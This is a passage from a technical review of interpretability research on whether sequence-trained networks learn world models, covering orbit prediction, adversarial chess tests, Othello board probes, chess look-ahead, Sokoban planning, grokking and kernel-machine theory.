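The trained networks seem to group boards partly by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they had different ones, and the other networks showed the same pattern. A network trained to output the whole board often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. These networks seem to have kept mainly the information their training task required, much as MuZero's model keeps what matters for reward.

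### Orbits without Newton's law

The same study trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on sequences of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Newton's laws determine these orbits from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Copies of the network trained on small tasks based on these quantities often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

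They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. With 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples, its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

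where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance.

The result shows that the network was not extrapolating by Newton's law, but it does not show that the network contains five strange laws of gravity. Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of predictions, and these five formulas may just be bad summaries of inaccurate predictions.

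The comparison system in this experiment was a nearest-neighbour predictor that used the two most similar stored cases. It received the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression on its predictions found the correct law in all five samples. A predictor that relies on stored examples can therefore pass the test if it has a good measure of similarity. The transformer's failure shows that it did not use the right state to compare cases, but passing would not have shown that it had learned a general law.

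### Replies to the orbit result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, agree that the network did not learn Newton's law and attribute this partly to its input. The original researchers had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, and the network started with a random code for each bin, so it had to learn from data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear fit for predicting position from its codes had an R² of 0.86.

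Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions in training, much as GameNGen's designers had done with frames. They varied how many past positions a network could use. With two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). With 100, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The networks with a longer history seem to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as in Johannes Kepler's geometric account of orbits. They also predicted more accurately than the two-position networks, so better prediction did not bring a network closer to Newton's law.

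The near-perfect reading of the force is weaker evidence than it looks. For a short time step Δt, a planet's position r and acceleration a satisfy

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t).

The acceleration is therefore close to a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions. A network that keeps its two input positions and accurately predicts the next one will almost inevitably contain the force's components in a form a linear probe can read. The sun's gravitational strength was also the same for every orbit in these simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues' network had to handle varying masses as well.

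In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the coordinate bins and next-token prediction but added other training objectives. Training a network to calculate each planet's angular momentum improved its forecasts, even though it did not use the calculated value when forecasting. Another objective was to predict how the network's internal code for a planet changes between frames, without any information about forces. In some versions, this made it easier to learn forces from 25 labelled points per orbit, and the predicted force directions were more accurate for orbits of a different shape and stars of a different mass. The benefits depended on how the network represented positions. The original failure therefore reflects particular choices about input and training and does not show that sequence prediction can never lead to a physical law. But in both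 studies, the researchers chose the changes with the structure of mechanics in mind.

### Searching for a game that breaks the model

Average scores can also hide errors in rare situations. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for those situations directly. They trained chess models on lists of moves and called a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history, so one counterexample shows that a model is not sound. This standard also avoids the taxi study's 1 per cent threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity consider arbitrary.

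Their strongest adversary plays White and makes only legal moves. For each legal move a after the history s, it finds the illegal reply b that the model M considers most likely. It then plays the move for which this probability is highest:

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ].

Each test began with ten moves from a game in the model's training data. The table shows results for models trained in the standard way, to predict the next part of a move. The models chose each part by sampling from their four most likely options. A game counts as broken if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly marks the game as over.

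| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games (%) | Games broken by a random opponent (%) | Games broken by the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| 2 million random | 99.14 | 88.6 | 99.5 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 70.3 | 95.8 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| 8 million by the chess program Stockfish | 99.77 | 32.6 | 78.7 |
| 16 million by people online | 99.85 | 24.6 | 65.4 |

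The model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move only 14 times in 10,000. If such errors occurred independently, about 13 per cent of games of average length (97 moves) would contain one. The search broke almost every game because it could steer towards positions where errors were likely. Playing the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, one of the detours Vafa and colleagues used, worked almost as well (94.4 per cent). But when the model always chose its most likely move instead of sampling, this method broke only 51.6 per cent of games, while the search broke 97.2 per cent. The Othello model that withstood those detours might therefore still fail under a stronger search.

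More training data helped. In the table, models trained on real games look safer than those trained on random ones. This seems to contradict the results for taxi routes and Othello, but Vafa and colleagues tested which legal continuations a model accepts, whereas a model is sound if the single move it chooses is always legal. A model that imitates good players concentrates on a few familiar moves, so it can avoid illegal ones without having learned most of the rules.

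To test this explanation, Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves. When the model trained on people's games always chose its most likely move, the search made it fail in about 39 per cent of games that began with familiar openings. The share rose to 67 per cent after 20 random moves and 86 per cent after 60. The model's apparent knowledge of the rules thus depended heavily on the game resembling those in its training data.

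Training a model to predict all legal moves, instead of only the move played, usually made it more resilient. With 10 million random games, the average game against the search lasted 81 moves instead of 51. But many of these models failed soon after move 150, the maximum length of a training game. The rules of chess do not change at move 150, so these failures suggest the models relied on the length of the history as well as the position.

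Some errors reproduced patterns in the training data. About 70 per cent of the online games ended early, usually because someone resigned, and a model trained on them often predicted that a game was over when legal moves remained. Resignations cannot explain all such errors, because models trained on random games, none of which ended by resignation, made them too.

### A correct state that goes unused

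One reply to these results is that a network may hold the right state but fail to use it. Probes give good evidence that the state is often present. They read the current location from the taxi models correctly at least 91 per cent of the time, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe reads the squares of an Othello board from a network with 98.6 per cent accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity trained some chess models to output the board as well as the next move. The version trained on 10 million random games got virtually every square right in ordinary games, yet the search still led it to make an illegal move in 97.6 per cent of games when it always chose its most likely move. Another test used an adversary designed to make the probe misread the board. Only 5 per cent of the illegal moves the model made in that test would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, so the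 network usually contained enough information to rule them out. But the probes read only the last layer, so the results don't show whether earlier layers used the board when choosing a move.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues' results also give the reply some support. They trained Othello networks to judge whether there were more black or white discs on the board, with a label for every position in a game. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not. Learning to predict moves therefore helps with a new task if there are enough examples. With only 100 random labels, many solutions fit the data, and the network may learn one that isn't based on the board. The inductive bias probe measures which solutions a network tends to learn under a particular training procedure, not everything the network contains.

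This reply supports the claim that a network represents the state, but accepting it means giving up much of the case for conceptual structure, which requires parts that work correctly in new situations. The reply also may not explain the taxi results. The probe's high accuracy was measured on ordinary routes, and a detour could make the model lose its location altogether. The lamp videos of Li, Wang and colleagues raised a similar problem, because a generator that had learned the law could still produce a wrong swing if it started from a wrong state. Running the location probe after each detour would help show whether the taxi model had lost its location, or still represented it but could not find a route from there.

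## Looking inside the network for the board and for planned moves

When a network fails, tests of its output cannot show whether it no longer represents the state or represents it without using it. To find out, researchers read the network's internal activations with probes, change them, and sometimes trace the calculations behind them. The best-studied case is the Othello network, where researchers looked for a representation of the current board. Evidence that networks also compute what will happen later comes mainly from networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

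### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc has to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens at E3, for instance, the white disc at E4 turns black. If White replies at D3, the black disc at D4 turns white. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc has to be worked out by following the flips.

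In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and nothing in the input indicated which squares are neighbours. One network learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the championship network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the random-game network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one.

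The researchers then tested whether the network had memorised whole games. Black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4, and they trained a network on 20 million random games that never opened with C5. Its error rate on sequences it had not seen was 0.02 per cent, which memorising whole games cannot explain.

The test is easier than it may sound. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may also have arisen in training. The four openings are reflections or rotations of one another, and C5 can still be played later in the game. A local rule that depends on a few squares would work regardless of the opening, so passing the test is not evidence against the network having learned a large collection of such rules.

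### Reading the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying at least 20.4 per cent of squares, compared with about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer. Their lowest error for the championship network was 9.4 per cent.

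This did not convince Mitchell (2025), who argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the moves fully determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Nonlinear probes of the untrained network were wrong on about a quarter of the squares, which partly answers her objection. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use, without working out the board.

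Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. The best probe was right on 99.6 per cent of squares, whereas linear probes classifying discs as black or white never exceeded about 75 per cent on the same network.

A little algebra shows how both results can be true. Let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for the opponent's. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

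c = p × m.

A linear probe can only add multiples of p and m, not multiply p by m. It will therefore fail to recover a disc's colour from a network that represents ownership and the current player separately, even though those two facts determine the colour. Coding discs by ownership also suits the game, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

Mitchell writes that this result made her reconsider, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the sequence) that draw only on one player's moves, switching between the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves at each turn.

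This alternation is right only while the players take turns. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the network's input does not mark the pass. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's preferred move was legal 99.94 per cent of the time overall but 98.67 per cent after a pass, so illegal moves were more than 20 times as common after a pass as overall.

### How much could a probe guess without flips?

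A probe can score well even if the network has not computed the board, because a lot about the board can be predicted from simple facts about the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how much by training predictors on summaries of the moves made without simulating any flips. The simplest summary contains only the move number and the position of the square. The next adds information about the last four moves, and the fullest also records whether anyone has played on the square, who did and how long ago. After E3 and D3, the fullest summary would show who played those moves but not that the discs at E4 and D4 had changed colour.

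The study calls the best score from such a summary the "floor". The table gives the percentage of squares that each predictor or probe got right. Always guessing "empty" would score 46 per cent.

| Source of the prediction | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 62 | 62 |
| Adding the last four moves | 66 | 66 |
| Adding who played there and when | 80 | 81 |
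| Network's activations, linear probe | 74 | 99 |
| Network's activations, nonlinear probe | 89 | 98 |

If F is the floor and A is the probe's accuracy, both as fractions, the probe covers a share

U = (A − F) / (1 − F)

of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. With the fullest summary as the floor, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covers 92 per cent of this distance. The nonlinear probe for black and white covers 45 per cent, and the linear probe for black and white is below the floor. In a further test, linear probes received the summary and the activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours" but did not help at all for black and white.

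The gap is easier to judge on occupied squares, which make up about 54 per cent of the total and are where flips matter. The fullest summary identifies their owner correctly 65 per cent of the time. The linear probe is wrong on 1.4 per cent of all squares, so even if every error fell on an occupied square, it would be right on about 97 per cent of them.

Most of the 2022 result therefore holds. The exception is the linear scores for black and white, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues already treated as a negative result. Their nonlinear probe may be better than the new study's, which was trained on less data. The original probe was right on 98.3 per cent of squares. If the floor was also about 80 per cent on its test positions, it covered more than 90 per cent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score.

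Li, Viégas and Wattenberg required that no equally simple function could read a learned world model directly from the input. The floor turns this yes-or-no condition into a quantity. A high score that beats the floor shows that the network has computed most effects of the flips, but not how it computed them. A predictor that used rough rules for flips would also beat the floor, so the network may still be using a collection of local rules.

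### Changing the board

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information. To test whether the network uses it, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, then checked whether the network's moves were legal on the altered board.

If N moves were legal on the altered board, the researchers took the network's N highest-rated moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Those two numbers are always equal, so each wrong move counts as two errors. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12, so at most 6 per cent of positions had an illegal move among the top N.

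The most important test used 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, so none could have appeared in the training data. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which means the predictions were completely right in at least 97 per cent of cases. The network combined the altered square correctly with the other 63, which is good evidence that it does not rely on a store of whole boards. The result also meets part of the definition of conceptual structure, because the representation of a disc works correctly in a new arrangement.

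Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results with a simpler method. If x is a set of activations and d is the direction that a linear probe uses for "mine", "yours" or "empty", they replaced x with

x′ = x + αd,

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding the right direction at every layer reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

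These interventions show that the represented board can control the network's choice of moves, but not that the choice always depends on it. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But changing the represented board late in the game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that it makes a quick guess in early layers and then refines it using the board.

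### How the network works out the board

Tracing a circuit means following a calculation through a network's weights and activations to see how each part produces the next. Nanda and colleagues found a simple circuit for identifying empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer pass along information about the moves played so far, and each move is evidence that its square is occupied. A linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads and 98.9 per cent after them.

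Ownership is harder because it depends on the history of flips. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person could, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. The network represents which discs the latest move flipped, and removing that information changes its predictions roughly as expected. When they removed it for a disc that had just flipped, average errors on the resulting board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

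The 2024 analysis suggests that the network instead combines many local rules, such as the one for updating B4, C4 and D4 after a move to A4. A single neuron implements this rule, and an earlier neuron switches that neuron off if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. The rule does not work for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict which moves are legal because edges and corners are more often legal late in the game.

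The analysis found something similar in how the network uses the board to choose moves. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken run of the opponent's discs lies between the chosen square and one of the player's own discs. Counting every square, direction and length of run gives 1,036 patterns. The network seems to have separate detectors for these patterns, whereas a short program could check them all with one procedure that steps across the opponent's discs until it reaches something else. For about three quarters of the patterns, the researchers found a neuron, in one of three later layers, that detected patterns for the same move almost without error.

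Switching off these detectors changed the network's output only modestly. In the middle layers, the probability of the move that a detector supported fell by an average of 1.5 per cent. In the last layer, it rose by 15 per cent, so detectors there mainly make moves less likely. Many neurons evidently contribute to each prediction, which may explain an example from Li, Hopkins and colleagues. When they changed a disc in one layer, the next layer partly restored the original, and they had to repeat the change in later layers to make it last.

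Mitchell compares the Othello network's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the ancient system of circles upon circles used to predict the planets' positions, and doubts that the rules could adapt to a 10-by-10 board. A table of 3-by-3 neighbourhoods would be more general in this respect, because its entries apply anywhere. But the researchers who analysed the network called local rules their best guess and could not rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside them. The design may also have favoured local rules, since the network cannot replay the game move by move and has no built-in way to apply one rule at every square.

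The evidence points to a mixture of the three hypotheses. The Othello network does not rely on a store of whole games or boards. It probably uses many local rules to work out the board and many more to choose moves, but the board itself is a shared representation that many rules can update and read. This makes the board a reusable part of the network, though not a compact account of the game. The network also does not readily reuse the board for new tasks, as the inductive bias probe showed by giving copies of it only a few labelled examples.

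### Looking ahead in chess

The Othello network only has to find moves that are legal now, so it can represent the current board without representing how the board will change. A strong chess player has more reason to consider future moves, because a move that looks bad may win two turns later.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They removed the full program's search through possible continuations. The network receives the board and produces its move in one pass through 15 layers, with separate activations for each square. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

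The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. In one, White wins only by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

To test this, the researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then replaced the activations for one square in one layer of the original run with those from the altered run, a technique called activation patching. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives it.

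In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move would land reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. By comparison, the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the immediate move lands. Setting this single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

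Other heads follow the ways that particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. When the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, while still allowing for the move itself. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

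The same heads seem to represent what a piece can do from its current square and from squares it might move to. This is the study's closest result to a reusable rule for how the game changes. But the network did not have to learn how pieces move from games alone, because its input encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up would land from the immediate move's landing square and the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the activations came from an untrained network. But an untrained network is a weak baseline. A better one would predict the follow-up from the board and the immediate move, without Leela's activations. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the probe.

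A memorised tactical pattern could explain some of the results. If a network had learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, its activations for h4 would matter even if it did not work through the moves in order. The piece-movement heads make this explanation less likely, since they suggest that the network works out the consequences of the follow-up. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, and that it uses similar mechanisms for different distances into the future. It is not obvious why a network that had only memorised separate patterns would do this.

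Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several continuations, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and their results were weaker when the opponent did not reply on the square where the first piece had landed. Leela's training also encouraged look-ahead, because the network learned from the results of an earlier model's searches.

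Even when look-ahead occurs, it does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed or other tendencies had outweighed it. The paper finds that learned priors override look-ahead, so a wrong move does not prove that the network failed to compute the right continuation.

### Planning in Sokoban

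In Sokoban, a player moves around walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Planning ahead matters because a box in the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent plays Sokoban better than MuZero, even though MuZero searches through a separate learned model and this agent has none. The agent is a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each action.

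Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square:

- In which direction, if any, will the agent next push a box off it?
- From which direction, if any, will the agent next step onto it?

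The researchers took the correct answers from what the agent later did. Each probe received only the 32 activation values for its own square, but it did far better than a probe given the visible contents of that square or of the 3-by-3 block around it. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also developed over time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan matched its later actions better. In some examples, a plan started as a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. Plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues interpret the changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they support this interpretation with examples rather than a measured effect.

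They intervened to test whether the plans influence the agent's actions. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, for either the agent or a box. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along that route, and its direction for the relevant movement at the start of the longer one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar strength instead. The table gives average success rates as percentages over 200 levels of each type.

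| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions also often succeeded, and their results for the agent's route varied widely between sets. Almost any disturbance along the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it. The clearest evidence comes from the box's route in layer 3, where probe directions succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones. To succeed there, the agent had to move the box along a particular path and still finish the level, which general damage to the network would rarely cause.

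These plans contain information about the game's dynamics, because an arrow on a square shows where a box will go. But the arrows do not show when each push will happen or where the other boxes will be at that moment, so the plans are not simulated future boards. An agent can therefore predict some consequences of its actions without having a complete transition function that researchers could use as a simulator.

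During training, the more accurately probes could read the agent's plan, the more additional levels the agent solved when given extra time to think. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network of the same design and found that extra thinking time began to help within 70 million training steps. With more training, this benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed extra time to solve the medium levels.

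Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent planning in levels with extra boxes, and in levels where walls appear or disappear. This resembles the moved-wall test for the ball's world, and an agent that had only memorised routes should fail it. However, they report no success rate, and the agent had an easier task than a network that learns from pixels, because its input labels every wall and its convolutions apply the same weights at every square.

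*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) finds the plan directly in particular channels of the network's memory, without using a probe to combine all 32 values. It also describes kernels that extend the plan across the board. Each kernel is a small set of weights that covers a 3-by-3 block. Because the same kernels operate everywhere, the network can extend a route in a new part of the board without a separate rule for each square, such as the Othello network's rule for A4.

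A traced mechanism like this allows more specific predictions than a probe or an intervention. Each use of a 3-by-3 kernel can extend a path by about one square, and the network has nine layers of computation before each action. Long, winding routes should therefore need more computation than short ones, even when both contain the same kinds of walls and turns. This prediction is approximate because the network can extend a path from both ends and has a shortcut that spreads summary information across the board.

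## Whether memorising excludes structure, and what a concept requires

Experiments on very small networks give reason to think that a network can both memorise examples and capture how a world works, although the question treats these as alternatives. The tasks in these experiments are so simple that researchers can describe the right answer completely and watch how a network's internals approach it during training.

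### Learning to add after memorising sums

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 71 comes after 70. It soon got all the training sums right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose quickly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

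The finished network adds by moving around five circles. Each circle has its own frequency k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52) and places the number a at ka/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the number 70 is at 980/113 turns, which is the same position as 76/113 because whole turns make no difference. The number 60 is at 49/113. Together they make 125/113, which is the same position as 12/113, where 17 is.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each position instead of the angle. If w = 2πk/113, it combines two numbers using the identities

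cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the five frequencies.

For c = 17, the difference a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns on every circle, so each cosine is 1. If all the circles have equal weight, the score is 5. For c = 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. The best wrong answers, 1 and 33, score 2.59. With a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so using several circles widens the gap between them.

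To check that the network relies on this method, Nanda and colleagues removed different frequencies from its output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the error rose by only 3 per cent.

The same kind of test shows when the method appeared. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it came to rely on them for the training sums, but its error on the other sums stayed high. Accuracy on the other sums jumped only afterwards, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, the network contained a general method that a test on unseen sums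 would have missed. A network that fails on unseen cases may therefore still contain a general method, although that method does not control its output.

The method is general enough to work for all 12,769 sums, but its circles would be useless for a different modulus because the number 113 determines the positions on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work that found a second method networks learn for this task, nicknamed "pizza", and showed that several methods can operate side by side in one network.

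### A map made from memorised edges

Addition has a rule for the network to find. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) gave networks facts that follow no rule. Their main example is a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. In each training example, the network is given a node and must predict one of its neighbours. The names of the nodes are arbitrary and no edge can be worked out from the others, so the network has to memorise every edge. If the nodes were the states of a game and the edges its moves, each example would be a memorised transition.

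A network could store the edges in two ways. Let Φ(u) be its internal code for node u. In a lookup table, the codes are unrelated to each other and a separate matrix W holds the edges, so the score for v as a neighbour of u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

The alternative is a geometric layout, with no separate table. The score is simply

Φ(u) · Φ(v),

which is high when the two codes point in similar directions. Neighbours then need similar codes, and this can make the codes of more distant nodes on the same path similar too.

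Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such a layout in transformers and in Mamba, another type of sequence model. After the models were trained on edges alone, their code for a path's last node was closer to the code for that path's first node than to the codes for other paths' first nodes. No training example had contained both the first and last nodes of a path.

This layout makes it easier to work out, from the last node of a path, which node comes first on the route from the centre. With a lookup table, a network would have to trace back up to ten edges internally, which should be very hard to learn if training gives feedback only on the final answer. The researchers trained networks on all the edges, and on this task for 75 per cent of the paths. Accuracy on the remaining paths reached up to 100 per cent, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Networks that had to keep their initial random codes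 failed.

It is still unclear why the layout forms. On small graphs, a lookup table forms within about 2 training steps, while the layout takes about 100. The layout appears even without weight decay, and even when a lookup table would fit in the network and take up about as much space. A partial explanation comes from simpler, two-layer networks. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying A by itself counts two-step routes, and higher powers count longer routes. These powers share A's eigenvectors, the directions that A only stretches or shrinks, but the most stretched directions increasingly dominate as the routes get longer. Training these networks favours the most stretched directions, so the codes end up with information about distant nodes.

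A ring of n nodes gives the clearest picture. Two of the leading directions place node j at an angle of 2πj/n, and the product of the codes for nodes i and j is then proportional to

cos(2π(i − j)/n).

This is highest for neighbours and falls steadily towards the opposite side of the ring. So a network that has memorised only which nodes are adjacent can arrange them in a circle, much like the circles for modular addition.

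A network can therefore memorise all its training facts and still store them in a form that supports new conclusions, though this is not guaranteed. In large graphs, the experiments depended on training with edges in both directions, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the layout with some lookup. They also warn that the layout may suggest links that do not exist, like the impossible streets in the taxi models' maps.

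### Is every trained network a store of examples?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that networks which seem to have learned general features are in effect stores of training examples. A kernel machine is a more flexible relative of the nearest-neighbour predictor. It compares a new case x with every training example xᵢ and adds up their contributions:

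y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

The kernel K measures similarity, and aᵢ is the weight of example i. Domingos proves that a network trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps can be written in this form, where b is the output of the untrained network.

The proof follows the effect of one example at a time. Training on xᵢ adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on xᵢ, and the same adjustment also changes the prediction for x. If ∇y(x) lists how much each weight affects the prediction for x, the size of this side effect depends on the overlap between ∇y(x) and ∇y(xᵢ). Adding up the overlap over the whole of training gives the kernel:

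K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt.

Two cases are similar in this sense if adjusting the weights for one of them also changes the prediction for the other.

A kernel machine can learn an exact law, so being one does not imply case-based generalisation. Suppose a model predicts how far a ball moves in one step as w × v, where v is the ball's speed and w is the only weight. The weight starts at 0, and the training data contain one ball with speed 1 and one with speed 2. Gradient descent on the squared error brings w to 1, which is the correct law for every speed. For a ball at speed 6, three times the fastest in training, the kernel form gives 1.2 from the first example and 4.8 from the second, which add up to the correct distance of 6. Here K is proportional to the product of the two speeds, so a training example's influence grows as the new ball gets faster, even though the new ball's speed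 is moving further from the example's.

Domingos observes something similar about a sine wave, whose peaks can be far apart and still be close by this measure. But he concludes that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that networks discover new representations, because their features are the gradients of a function that the designers chose beforehand. This goes too far, because the gradients also depend on the weights, so the measure of similarity changes as the network learns. The formula is also less restrictive than it looks because, as Domingos acknowledges, aᵢ and b can differ for every new case. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extend the theorem to training steps of ordinary size, with an error term, and find this dependence on the new case hard to interpret. In their experiments, the kernel helped to explain networks on simple tasks. On the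 harder task of recovering a shape from its boundary, networks failed on shapes that differed too much from the training examples.

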